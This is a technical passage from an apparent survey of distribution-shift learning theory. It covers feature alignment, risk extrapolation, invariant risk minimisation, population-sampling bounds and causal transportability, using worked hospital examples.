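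Target labels matter in a different way for methods without a fixed class of predictors, such as nearest neighbours, which copy the labels of the most similar records. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) uses another exponent, γ, to measure how quickly the source data thin out around typical target inputs. Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* shows how γ determines the number of target labels that a set of source labels is worth. If the probability of illness changes smoothly with two features and the target patients are spread fairly evenly, a million source labels are worth about a million target labels when γ = 0, and about a thousand when γ = 4.

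The same analysis shows that unlabelled target data improve these rates by at most a constant factor. The apparent conflict with the benefits that Ben-David and Urner prove comes from different assumptions. The nearest-neighbour result assumes smooth labels and source records near every target input, so knowing the target's inputs adds little. In the two-predictor problem, the labels are erratic, and the target inputs are the only evidence about which half matters.

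### Deciding which labels to buy

A team can also use unlabelled data to check whether it needs target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a procedure for a team that can buy labels from either population at different prices. The team spends equal amounts on both, doubling the budget each round. After each round, it takes all the predictors that fit the source labels about as well as the best one and checks how much they disagree with the best one on unlabelled target inputs. The team can stop if they hardly disagree, because the source labels are then sufficient, or once the target labels alone are sufficient. The total cost is close to that of the cheaper option, even though the team didn't know in advance which one that was.

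When source scores lie in [0, 1] and [3, 4] and target scores lie in the gap, the thresholds that fit the source give conflicting predictions for every target patient, so the procedure correctly keeps requesting target labels. But it assumes that the best predictor on the source is also the best on the target, and the team cannot check this with unlabelled data. In the colour and shape example, with enough source labels, only the colour rule still fits the sources well. No other rule is then left to conflict with it, so the team may stop with a model that is wrong on 90% of the target.

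## Does invariance across the training domains carry over to new ones?

Pooled training ignores which source each record came from. A team with no data from the new hospital can use that information to look for a property that stays the same at every source, hoping it also holds elsewhere. The property could be the distribution of certain features, the error rate of a predictor, or the relationship between features and labels.

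### Features with the same distribution everywhere

We can split a neural network into an encoder φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its features, and a classifier, which predicts the label from those features. The classical bound applies to features as well as to raw inputs, with the discrepancy and the joint error calculated for classifiers that use only the features. An encoder that makes two populations' features look alike therefore reduces the discrepancy.

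Adversarial training searches for such an encoder by adding another network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict from the features which population an input came from. The encoder is trained to keep the label error low and the discriminator's error high. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the estimated discrepancy is 0.

In domain generalization, researchers can compare the sources only with one another. Albuquerque and colleagues train one discriminator per source to separate that source from the others. For 20 sources this takes 20 discriminators, while comparing every pair would take 190. Each training step draws a batch from every source, updates the discriminators, updates the classifier, and then changes the encoder to lower the label loss and raise the discriminators' losses.

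Comparing each source with the rest is enough to control the differences between pairs. Let M_i be the average of all the sources except D_i. With k sources,

D_i − D_j = ((k − 1)/k)·[(D_i − M_i) − (D_j − M_j)].

Suppose each of k sources differs from the average of the others by at most η on every region where two classifiers disagree. Then any two sources differ by at most 2η(k − 1)/k on those regions, which is 1.6η for five sources.

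Training for invariance across the sources shrinks ε, the largest discrepancy between two sources in the bound of Albuquerque and colleagues. It does not directly shrink γ, the distance from the target to the hull, because training uses no target data. In their experiments with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the held-out domain's features also became harder to distinguish from the sources' features in most cases. This is encouraging, but a team without target data would have to assume that the same happens for its own target.

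Even when ε = γ = 0, the target error can be high if the labelling rule changes. In the example with shape and colour, suppose both labels are equally common. Half the images are then red at both sources and at the target, so an encoder that keeps only the colour produces the same feature distribution everywhere, as does one that keeps only the shape. Training selects colour because it has the lower source error, 15% against 25%, but it is wrong on 90% of the target. The alignment penalty cannot prevent this because it is zero for both encoders.

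### Aligned features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that alignment can even destroy a good solution. In its example, source scores are uniform on [−1, 0], and patients are ill if their score is above −0.5. Target scores are uniform on [1, 2], and patients are ill if their score is below 1.5. A rule that classifies patients as ill when their score is between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for everyone in both populations.

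Now let the encoder add 1 to every source score and subtract 1 from every target score. Both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1], so they match perfectly. But source patients are ill when the feature is above 0.5, and target patients are ill when it is below 0.5. Whatever a classifier answers for a given feature, it is right in one population and wrong in the other, so

R_S(h) + R_T(h) = 1

for every classifier h. A perfect source error of 0 means a target error of 100%.

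The classical bound remains true. If H contains rules of the form "ill inside an interval", the raw scores have a discrepancy of 1 and a joint error λ of 0. The encoder reduces the discrepancy to 0 but raises λ to 1. This doesn't improve the total, and it moves the problem from the discrepancy, which the team can estimate, to λ, which it can't.

An encoder that instead replaced each target score x with 2 − x would have worked. The target features would again be uniform on [0, 1], and patients with features above 0.5 would be ill in both populations. The two encoders treat the source identically and produce the same distribution of target features, so the source labels and unlabelled target scores give no reason to prefer either one.

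### When the label frequencies differ

Alignment also causes errors whenever the disease is more common in one population than in the other. Suppose 50% of source patients and 10% of target patients are sick. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, any classifier that uses them labels the same fraction q of patients as sick in both. Its error is at least |0.5 − q| at the source and |q − 0.1| at the target, so the two errors sum to at least 40%. Without alignment, a good model could have an error of a few percent in each population.

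Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that allows for imperfect alignment:

R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½·(d_labels − d_features)²,

provided that d_labels is at least as large as d_features. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two label distributions and between the two feature distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the relative entropy of each distribution to their average. For label frequencies of 50% and 10% with perfect alignment, the bound is only 7.3%, much weaker than the 40% from the direct argument. Vuong and colleagues cite a version closer to the direct argument, in which the distance between label frequencies is at most the distance between features plus the two errors. Neither version covers the example with opposite labels, where half the patients are ill in both populations.

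If the encoder aligns two labelled source populations, any conflict between alignment and accuracy shows up as higher training error, and the team can weaken the alignment. In domain adaptation, one of the two populations is the unlabelled target, so training error can stay low while target error rises. Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern when they adapted digit classifiers between collections with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising.

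They also prove an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules. They conclude that if the rule is shared, matching the distributions and achieving a low source error are sufficient. This also requires the rule to belong to H, a condition their theorem omits. In the earlier example, where everyone with an odd score is healthy and everyone with an even score is ill, "always healthy" has no source error, the discrepancy for threshold rules is 0.002, and the labelling rule is shared. The bound would be 0.002, but the predictor is wrong for every target patient.

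### Lost information and incomplete coverage

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that an encoder that discards information can only lower the discrepancy and can only raise λ. The classifier has fewer possible rules, so fewer pairs of rules can disagree, but fewer rules are available to fit both populations.

In their example, points lie in a square centred on zero and are labelled "ill" in the upper half. Source points occupy the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points occupy the other two. Each coordinate on its own is uniform in both populations. An encoder that keeps only the vertical coordinate allows a classifier that is perfect in both populations. An encoder that keeps only the horizontal coordinate also allows a perfect source classifier, "ill on the left", but that classifier is wrong for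 every target point. The full inputs satisfy covariate shift, but the horizontal coordinate does not, because points on the left are ill in the source population and healthy in the target population.

Johansson and colleagues also argue that equal distributions are more than a team needs. If the source covers every kind of target input and the labelling rule is shared, a source-trained model can succeed even when the proportions differ. They therefore bound the target risk by the sum of three terms:

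- the source risk, with each input weighted by the ratio of its target density to its source density, except where the source density is below a chosen cut-off, where the weight is 1
- the maximum loss times the extra probability that the target gives to inputs below the cut-off
- a term for label information that the encoder discards and that matters more at the target than at the source

Suppose a tenth of the target patients are of a kind absent from the source, and the rest are split evenly between two age groups with error rates of 2% and 12%. The first term is 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 12% = 6.3% and the second is 10%, so they sum to 16.3%. The third term is zero if the encoder is invertible, but otherwise nobody can estimate it without target labels.

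Johansson and colleagues tested the argument by training on all ten handwritten digits and removing more and more digits from the unlabelled target set. Adversarial alignment did worse as they removed more digits, even though the source still covered every target image. This is stronger evidence than the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues, because only the label frequencies changed. When Johansson and colleagues kept the learned features but refitted the classifier with target labels, it was almost as accurate as a network trained fully on the target. The encoder had therefore kept most of the label information, and the failure came from matching images of different digits to one another.

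### Can better alignment avoid these problems?

The objections prove that alignment is insufficient, but it can still be useful. When the target digits are overlaid on colour photographs, the plain source digits cover none of the target images, so a bound based on coverage of the raw inputs is uninformative. Alignment still improves accuracy substantially on this task when the digit frequencies are similar between source and target.

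Limiting the encoder's flexibility is one way to avoid bad alignments. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe two populations in a plane with slightly different label frequencies. A linear encoder cannot match them perfectly but achieves the lowest possible target error. A flexible encoder matches them perfectly by pairing the wrong classes, and its target error is 100%. In their experiments on reviews, objects and digits, adding layers to the encoder first lowered the target error and then raised it. They add a penalty for the encoder's flexibility to the classical bound, but the new bound still contains a joint error that requires target labels to compute.

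Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the encoder nearly invertible, for example by requiring another network to reconstruct the input from the features. This would rule out the encoder that drops the vertical coordinate, but not the one that shifts the two intervals on top of each other, if the reconstruction network is told which population each feature came from. The shift loses no information within either population. Other methods align the features separately within each class, which removes the conflict over label frequencies, but when the target is unlabelled they have to guess its classes first.

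### Equal risks on affine combinations

A constant error rate gives a cleaner guarantee than constant features. Suppose the target is an affine combination of the sources, T = Σ_i w_i·D_i. The mixture identity still holds and the weights sum to 1, so if h has the same risk r on every source, then

R_T(h) = Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) = r·Σ_i w_i = r.

This is why the shape rule keeps its 25% error in the shape-and-colour example, where the target has weights of −7 and 8 on the sources, while the colour rule's error rises to 90%.

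In this example, the guarantee holds well beyond the hull. With weight a on the second source and 1 − a on the first, the colour rule's error is 10% + 10%·a, and the shape rule's error is 25% for every a. The combination is a valid distribution for any a from −1, where the colour rule is always right, to 9, where it is always wrong. The hull covers only the values from 0 to 1, a tenth of that range.

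Larger weights eventually produce negative probabilities. If 20% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another are 60 or over, weights of −2 and 3 would give a hospital where 140% are 60 or over and −40% are younger. The hospital with 70% is a valid affine combination, with weights −0.25 and 1.25. If the team knew these weights, it could calculate any predictor's error there from the two source errors, even if they differed, but the weights are usually unknown, which is why equal risks matter.

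Negative weights also magnify small differences between the source errors. In the colour example, a predictor with 25% error at the first source and 26% at the second has 33% error at the target. Estimating each source error from 10,000 records gives a margin of error of about 0.85 percentage points at 95% confidence. The weights −7 and 8 increase that margin to about 9 points at the target, so the team would need far more data to verify the guarantee there than inside the hull.

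### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, turn this idea into a training objective. They minimise the worst risk over all affine combinations in which no weight is below −b. The maximum has a simple formula:

1. Write each weight as w_i = −b + v_i. The v_i are non-negative and, for k sources, sum to 1 + kb.
2. The combined risk is then −b·Σ_i R_i + Σ_i v_i·R_i.
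3. It is largest when the source with the highest risk, R_max, receives all of the v_i, which gives (1 + kb)·R_max − b·Σ_i R_i.
4. Rearranging gives R_max + b·Σ_i (R_max − R_i).

With b = 0, the objective is worst-source minimisation. A positive b adds a penalty for every source whose risk is below the worst, and as b grows without limit, the penalty forces all the risks to be equal. The objective is 20% + b × 10% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule, so training selects the shape rule once b exceeds ½. Pooled training and worst-source minimisation both select the colour rule.

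A simpler version penalises the variance of the source risks. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives the formula as

Σ_i R_i(h) + β·Var(R_1(h), …, R_k(h)),

and explains that Krueger and colleagues found it easier to optimise. With the error rates above, the colour rule scores 0.30 + 0.0025β and the shape rule 0.50, so β must exceed 80 before shape wins. In tests on the coloured digits, a strong penalty raised the risk on the training domains but made the network rely on shape.

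However, a team can also equalise risks by raising the lower ones. In the earlier example with noisy labels at the fifth hospital, two models both have 20% error there. At each of the other four hospitals, the first model has 3% error and the second has 19%. With b = ½, the objective is 54% for the first model and 22% for the second, so minimising it selects the second model, which is worse at four hospitals and no better at the fifth. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poorly fitted source from an inherently noisy one.

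Equal risks also protect only against affine combinations of the sources. A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates this. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y is X₁ plus noise with variance 10 at one source and 20 at the other, and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1 at both.

Predicting Y from X₂ gives an average squared error of 1 at both sources, while predicting it from its cause, X₁, gives errors of 10 and 20. Pooled training and requiring equal risks across sources therefore both favour X₂. But if something other than Y determines X₂ at the target, such as a broken instrument that always returns one million, predictions from X₂ become useless while those from X₁ are unaffected. No affine combination of the two sources contains a broken instrument, so the equal-risk guarantee does not apply to this target.

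### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to find the cause in cases like this. The method looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal at every source, and among those it minimises the total source risk. For squared loss or log loss, the expected label for a given feature value must therefore be the same at every source.

In the regression example, the expected value of Y given X₁ is X₁ at both sources. Given X₂, it is 0.952·X₂ at one source and 0.976·X₂ at the other. The method rejects X₂ because of this change, though a change this small is hard to detect in limited data. In the first shape-and-colour example, shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time at both sources, while colour does so 90% of the time at one and 80% at the other. The method again keeps the stable feature, but only if the loss depends on the predictor's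 confidence. Under 0-1 loss, the best rule based on colour is to follow the colour at both sources, so the change in its reliability doesn't lead the method to reject it.

Finding such features exactly requires solving an optimisation problem inside another one. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the network's output φ(x) as the prediction and multiplies it by a number s. It minimises

Σ_i [ R_i(φ) + μ·(slope of R_i(s·φ) at s = 1)² ],

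where μ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the risk at some source, the slope there is not zero and the penalty applies.

Kamath and colleagues show that this version can miss the invariance it is meant to find, and can then do worse on new domains than pooled training. Consider their case from earlier in which shape is right 90% of the time everywhere, and colour 80% and 75% at the sources but 10% at the target. Code shape, colour and label as −1 or +1, and let the loss be half the squared difference. The score

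0.625·shape + 0.331·colour

has zero slope at both sources. In fact its slope is zero however well colour matches the label, so adding more sources of this kind would not reveal the problem.

| Score | Average source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, as above | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Best score from shape alone | 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 therefore selects the score that uses colour, even with an unlimited penalty, and has a higher loss at the target than pooled training, whose loss there is about 0.3. The predicted labels still follow shape, so the higher loss comes from the confidence of the predictions. A strong penalty on unequal risks would select shape alone here, although the same penalty selected the wrong variable in the regression example. Kamath and colleagues also find that invariant risk minimisation is extremely sensitive to sampling error.

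The positive guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues is for linear models. With d input features and an encoder that keeps r independent combinations of them, invariance at the sources implies invariance everywhere if there are more than

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different sources. For d = 100 and r = 10, that means more than 100 sources. Each source rules out one more way of combining the features, and the theorem needs enough of them to leave only the stable combinations. Arjovsky and colleagues report that two sources were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

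*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) explains why it is hard to guarantee that invariance carries over to new domains. Unless the training domains cover the range of the unstable features, a nonlinear predictor can match the best invariant predictor on almost all of the training data and still rely on the unstable features in a new domain. The invariance penalty is barely higher for such a predictor, because it only measures behaviour where there are training data. If the relationship between the unstable features and the label reverses in the new domain, the predictor can be wrong for nearly everyone there.

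### A repeated game between learner and adversary

Rosenfeld and colleagues ask whether any method can extrapolate better than retraining on everything seen so far. Interpolation again means being tested on mixtures of a fixed set of domains, and extrapolation means being tested on affine combinations in which no weight is below −b.

In a single round, the learner chooses a predictor and an adversary chooses the combination of sources to test it on. If the adversary is limited to mixtures, it does best by choosing the worst source. If it can use affine combinations, it does best by giving the worst source as much weight as possible and every other source a weight of −b, as in risk extrapolation. Both games reduce to comparing finitely many cases, so Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a single round does not capture why extrapolation should be harder.

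They therefore study a game with many rounds:

1. The learner chooses a predictor.
2. The adversary chooses weights on the fixed domains.
3. The learner incurs the predictor's risk on that combination, sees the combination and may retrain.

The goal is low regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds t, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best single predictor. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount as a function of the model's parameters.

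For interpolation, an adversary can force any learner's regret to be of order log t after t rounds, unless one predictor is optimal for every domain. Retraining on all past domains, which is source-risk minimisation, achieves this order. For example, the outcome might always be 0 at one hospital and always 1 at another, with the learner predicting a single number and its loss being the squared error. Retraining then predicts the average of past outcomes, and regret grows by at most 1/t in round t. After 1,000 rounds, total regret is at most 7.5, or 0.0075 per round.

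For extrapolation, the subtracted losses can remove the upward curve. Let the losses at two domains be β² and β⁴ + β²/2, where β is the model's only parameter. Weights of 2 and −1 give 1.5β² − β⁴, which falls without limit as β grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues use such combinations to prove three results:

- If the adversary can respond to each of the learner's choices, no method can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than t.
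- If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, achieving slower growth is NP-hard. A fast method could be used to find, to within a factor of two, the largest group of points in a network with no links between them, which is a known NP-hard problem.
- Ignoring computing time, the best possible regret against that weaker adversary is of order √t. Retraining with random noise added to the objective achieves this, given a routine that can solve non-convex problems.

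Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 9 for interpolation and 100 for extrapolation, so the statistical difference is moderate. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the computational gap as exponential, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time methods, and only if P and NP differ.

The computational gap, however, comes entirely from combinations with negative probabilities, which cannot describe real populations. At β = 2, the combined loss above is −10, and no group of patients can have a negative squared error. If the loss on each example is strongly convex, as the game assumes, then its average over any genuine distribution is strongly convex too. Ordinary retraining therefore keeps its regret of order log t for affine combinations that are genuine distributions, including the target in the colour example, as long as the slopes of the losses are bounded.

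### How can pooled training be optimal and still fail?

Source-risk minimisation is optimal in this game in that no method has a better order of regret against the worst sequence, but it is not optimal in the single-round game. With b = 7, pooled training chooses the colour rule, whose worst error over affine combinations is 90%, compared with 25% for the shape rule.

A simplified version of the repeated game with only these two rules shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the learner first sees 100 domains in which colour has an average error of 15%, then a series of reversed domains in which its error is 90%. Shape has 25% error throughout. Pooled training keeps using colour until colour's average error over all past domains exceeds 25%, which happens after 16 reversed domains.

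| | Average error, first 100 domains | Error, next 16 domains | Average over all 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything | 15% | 90% | 25.3% |
| Shape rule throughout | 25% | 25% | 25.0% |

The learner's gains in the ordinary domains almost exactly offset its losses in the reversed ones, so its regret is tiny, but those gains do not help the patients at the 16 reversed hospitals. The regret guarantee suits a company that updates its model after every deployment and cares about average performance. A hospital that will use a fixed model once needs a guarantee for a single round, and a predictor with equal risks can be much better in that setting. That predictor is 10 percentage points less accurate in every ordinary domain, so it is worth using only if a reversal is likely enough or harmful enough.

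Because pooled training is optimal in their game but often fails in practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues instead suspect that reweighting a fixed set of domains is a poor model of how new domains differ from old ones.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues (2025) define success as being optimal in every domain, so a method must be optimal in every source domain to succeed. They add a second necessary condition, that the encoder must keep all the information about the features that determine the label. An encoder that keeps both shape and colour meets this condition, however the classifier uses them, but one that keeps only colour fails it, and no later classifier can recover the lost information.

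Given optimality at every source, and sources that cover all values of the determining features, any one of three further conditions is sufficient:

- The encoder keeps only the determining features.
- The sources cover every combination of determining and incidental features.
- The predictor stays optimal after every transformation of the inputs that leaves the determining features unchanged.

Data augmentation relies on the third condition. Recolouring the digits at random would remove the advantage of the colour rule. But the team has to know that colour is incidental to the task, as it is for digits but not for traffic lights.

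Vuong and colleagues argue that a team can't verify the sufficient conditions with only a few sources, and that methods designed to meet them often violate the necessary ones. Aligning features raises source error when label frequencies differ between sources, and equalising risks raises it when some sources are noisier than others. Compressing the features as far as the source labels allow may discard a feature that determines the label. When they increased the compression for a model trained on photos, paintings and cartoons, its accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, though accuracy on photos in a comparable test hardly changed. They suggest that combining several networks helps because different networks retain different features.

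Their own method groups inputs by their predicted label probabilities, then aligns the sources only within each group. If one predictor gives correct probabilities at every source, the label frequencies within a group are the same across sources, so the conflict identified by Zhao and colleagues disappears. In the colour example, no predictor that uses both features can do this, because the same shape and colour indicate different label probabilities at the two sources.

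The opposite case, in which a shortcut matches the label perfectly at every source and never at the target, is harder to detect. If both labels are equally common everywhere, a predictor that uses the shortcut passes every test of invariance, because its features have the same distribution at every source, its risks are all 0, and the same classifier is optimal at every source. The target is not an affine combination of the sources, since every such combination would also give the shortcut zero error. Testing for invariance can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability varies between the sources. A team that sees no variation cannot tell whether it has found a stable rule or has too few kinds of source.

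## Which further assumptions give a guarantee for an unseen population?

If the target lies outside the hull, a property that holds at every source may fail at the target, and whether it will cannot be determined from the source records alone. A guarantee therefore needs additional knowledge, such as how this population came to be the target, which of the processes behind the records can change, or what form the true labelling rule takes.

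### Populations drawn at random from a pool

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, assume that the N sources and the target are independent draws from one pool of possible populations, much as ordinary learning theory assumes that records are independent draws from one population. Each source supplies n records. The target may be far from the convex hull of the sources. The guarantee is for the average risk over the pool and does not cover the risk in any particular population.

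For a predictor fixed in advance, the guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a team tests a model at N hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and learns each hospital's error rate exactly. Those N rates are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the expected value of each is the pool average. With 95% confidence, their mean is therefore within √(log 40 / 2N) of the pool average:

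| Test hospitals | Margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 738 | 0.05 |

Collecting more records per hospital does not shrink these margins, because they already assume exact error rates. The uncertainty comes from the hospitals the team never visited. If the model fails completely at a fifth of the hospitals in the pool, a random sample of five has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of including none of them. In that case, even a million records from each sampled hospital would not reveal the problem.

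The margins allow for the worst possible spread of error rates, and real rates usually vary less. For test error rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8%, a standard t-interval gives a pool average of 4% plus or minus 2.9 points. But that interval assumes error rates across the pool are roughly normally distributed, and five hospitals are too few to check whether a small group in the pool has a far higher rate.

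Spreading the same number of records over more hospitals makes the estimated average error rate much more precise. Suppose hospitals' error rates average 10% over the pool, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated average is 2.3 points with 1,000 records from each of five hospitals, and 1.2 points with 250 from each of twenty.

### The chance that the next population is the worst so far

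A team may care less about the pool average than about the next hospital. Suppose the N test hospitals and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the N + 1 hospitals is equally likely. Each is then equally likely to have the highest error rate, so the new hospital's rate exceeds all N test rates with probability at most

1/(N + 1).

Ties can only lower this probability. With five test hospitals it is at most 17%, and reducing it to 5% takes 19.

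If the five rates above come from test hospitals, the sixth hospital has an error rate above 8% with probability at most one in six. This exchangeability bound applies to any hospital from the pool, but it doesn't limit how far above 8% the rate can be. For the same five rates, the mixture identity gives a limit of 8% that always holds, but only for mixtures of the five hospitals.

The probability of one in six is an average over the choice of both the test hospitals and the new one. For a particular set of five independently drawn test hospitals, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of the pool does worse than the worst of them. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 test hospitals.

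The hospitals that supplied the training data do not count towards N. The model was fitted to their records, so its error there tends to be lower than at a new hospital, and exchangeability fails. Exchangeability also fails if the next hospital differs systematically from those tested, which the test results alone cannot rule out. For example, the hospitals that volunteer for the study may be large teaching hospitals, while the next one to buy the model is a rural clinic. Or every hospital may replace its scanners after the study ends.

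### Learning from a sample of populations

Choosing a predictor after seeing the data widens the margin, as it does for a single distribution. With 1,000 candidate predictors, the union bound gives a margin of 0.23 for 100 hospitals. For five hospitals, the margin is 1.03, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, prove a bound for kernel methods. Up to constants that depend on the kernels and the loss, the gap between the training error and the pool average is at most

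(log(N/δ)/n)^(α/2) + 1/√N + √(log(1/δ)/N),

where α is 1 for the common Gaussian-type kernels. As the number of records per population grows, the first term disappears but the other two remain.

Blanchard and colleagues' predictor uses both the patient's record and the unlabelled records of the patient's whole hospital. This can help when scanners differ. Suppose scores at each hospital are uniform on an interval from c to c + 1, where c depends on the scanner, and patients are ill if their score is above the midpoint. A fixed threshold of 0.5 classifies every patient correctly where c is 0 but misclassifies 40% of patients where c is 0.4. Using the hospital's average score as the threshold classifies every patient correctly at both. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the input distribution always determines the labelling rule, the best predictor of this kind is optimal in almost every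 population in the pool.

The condition fails if some hospitals have high scores because their patients are sicker. If scores at such a hospital run from 0.4 to 1.4 and the correct threshold is still 0.5, comparing each patient's score with the hospital's average misclassifies 40% of patients. Two hospitals with identical scores may then need different rules, and no method that uses only the unlabelled records can choose the right rule for both.

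*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the average error over the pool of populations for predictors that do not use the new population's records. The bound has an additional complexity term because a model can overfit to the training populations as well as to the training records. The paper therefore predicts that the best model for new populations will be simpler than the best model for new records from familiar populations.

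In their 2026 extension of Rademacher theory, Wang and colleagues restate that bound with a sampling term that shrinks as the total number of records grows. This version cannot be right, because the complexity terms are zero for a single fixed predictor, and it would then imply that enough records from one hospital determine the average error over the whole pool.

Their own theorem has separate terms for populations and records. The sampling term for N populations is of order

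√( (C − 1)·log(2/δ) / (K·N) ),

where K is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space and C measures how much populations differ. C is the largest exponentiated Rényi divergence of order 2, written d₂ earlier, of any population in the pool from the pool's average population. For 1,000 equally common hospitals with no inputs in common, C is 1,000. The theorem requires C to be finite and K to be positive.

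C appears in this term because it limits how much a predictor's risk can vary between populations. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a predictor's risks in two such populations differ by at most √(C − 1). If all the populations are alike, a few of them represent the pool well. This argument doesn't use curvature. The limit that Wang and colleagues derive from curvature is smaller only if K exceeds 8.

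In the image experiments, the gap between target error and training error was usually smaller when the feature space was more curved and when there were more source domains. Photographs were an exception in both tests. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a lower target error, because the gap also shrinks when training error rises.

### Average promises, worst-case promises and sets of labels

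A predictor with an average error of 5% over the pool could still be wrong about every patient at one hospital in twenty. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) instead try to limit the share of populations in which a predictor performs unacceptably. They also let the predictor return several labels when a single label would be unsafe, so a patient's result might be "ill", "healthy" or "either".

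They judge a predictor by its recall for each label, which is the share of patients with that label whose predicted set includes it. The predictor fails on a population if, for any label, the share of patients whose set omits their correct label is γ or more. With γ = 10%, a successful predictor includes the correct label for more than 90% of sick patients and more than 90% of healthy ones. If the target population is in the convex hull of the sources, a predictor that succeeds at every source also succeeds at the target, because the target's recall for each label is a weighted average of the sources' recalls.

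For the pool, the theory counts populations the way ordinary VC theory counts records. Let V be the largest number of populations for which the predictors in H can produce every pattern of success and failure. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that, if V is finite, about

(V + log(1/δ))/ε²

populations are enough to estimate every predictor's failure share to within ε, apart from constants. If V is infinite, no number of populations is enough for all pools.

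V can be infinite even for very simple predictors. With one feature, linear rules can produce every pattern on at most twice as many populations as there are labels, but with two or more features there is no limit on the number of populations.

An example in the plane shows why. Suppose the sick patients in each population lie around a circle, and a straight line cuts off about a tenth of them. As the line rotates, small bumps in the density determine whether that share is just above or just below 10%. We can choose the bumps separately for each population so that every combination of successes and failures occurs at some position of the line. Ordinary VC theory rules this out for linear rules on individual records, but a population is a whole distribution and can vary in infinitely many ways.

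*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a similar "domain shattering dimension". Its upper and lower limits on the number of training populations needed differ only by logarithmic factors, although the lower limit uses a slightly stricter error threshold. As stated, the lower limit can't apply to every pool, because a team that already knows one predictor that does well throughout the pool needs no training populations, however large the dimension is.

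A restriction on the populations can rescue learning. Tsibulsky and colleagues assume that the d features of each class follow a normal distribution in every population, with a covariance matrix that differs between populations only in scale. A linear set-valued predictor that succeeds at every source then fails in at most a share ε of the pool, provided there are about

|Y|²·(d + log(|Y|/δ))/ε²

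sources, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, ten features, ε = 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 5,500 populations before constants. The figure is probably pessimistic, since the usual argument for predictors with no training failures gives a dependence on 1/ε, up to a logarithm, instead of 1/ε².

They tested two ways to build the sets. Robust conformal prediction trains one ordinary classifier, finds the score threshold that each source needs for 90% recall, and includes a label if its score passes any of those thresholds. SET-COVER trains a network to keep the sets small while maintaining 90% recall at every source. The table gives the share of new populations with at least 90% recall for every label, and the median set size in brackets:

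| Task | Single label | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, 2 labels | 63% (1) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Land use in satellite images, 3 labels | 8% (1) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Animals in camera-trap images, 3 labels | 71% (1) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

The high success rate of robust conformal prediction on tumours is less useful than it seems, because a typical set size of 1.79 means that about four images in five are given both possible labels. The satellite result is more impressive because a small increase in set size brings a large gain. But more than a quarter of the new populations still miss the target, and the theorem for normal distributions does not cover neural networks on images.

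### Known causal structure

A team that cannot treat the next hospital as a random draw may still know how that hospital's records are generated. A structural causal model gives each variable a mechanism, a function of the variable's causes and unobserved influences. A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to the variable it affects. A selection diagram adds a marker for every variable whose mechanism might differ between a source and the target.

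The theory of transportability studies when source data and a selection diagram together determine a quantity in the target population. Often they don't, and for those cases *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) looks for the largest target risk compatible with the data and the diagram.

Covariate shift gives the simplest such limit. It assumes that the distribution of inputs can change but the mechanism for the label cannot. In the earlier example with two age groups, the model errs on 2% of younger and 12% of older patients. If hospitals differ only in their age mix, no hospital can have an error rate above 12%.

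An example from the paper is more instructive. Put in medical terms, it concerns dust exposure and lung disease. The first hospital has these patients:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 18.25% | 4.75% |
| Not exposed | 4.75% | 72.25% |

The model predicts illness only for exposed patients, so its error is 9.5%. At a second hospital, where 86% of patients are exposed, its error is about 5%. The new hospital shares its disease mechanism with the first hospital and its exposure mechanism with the second.

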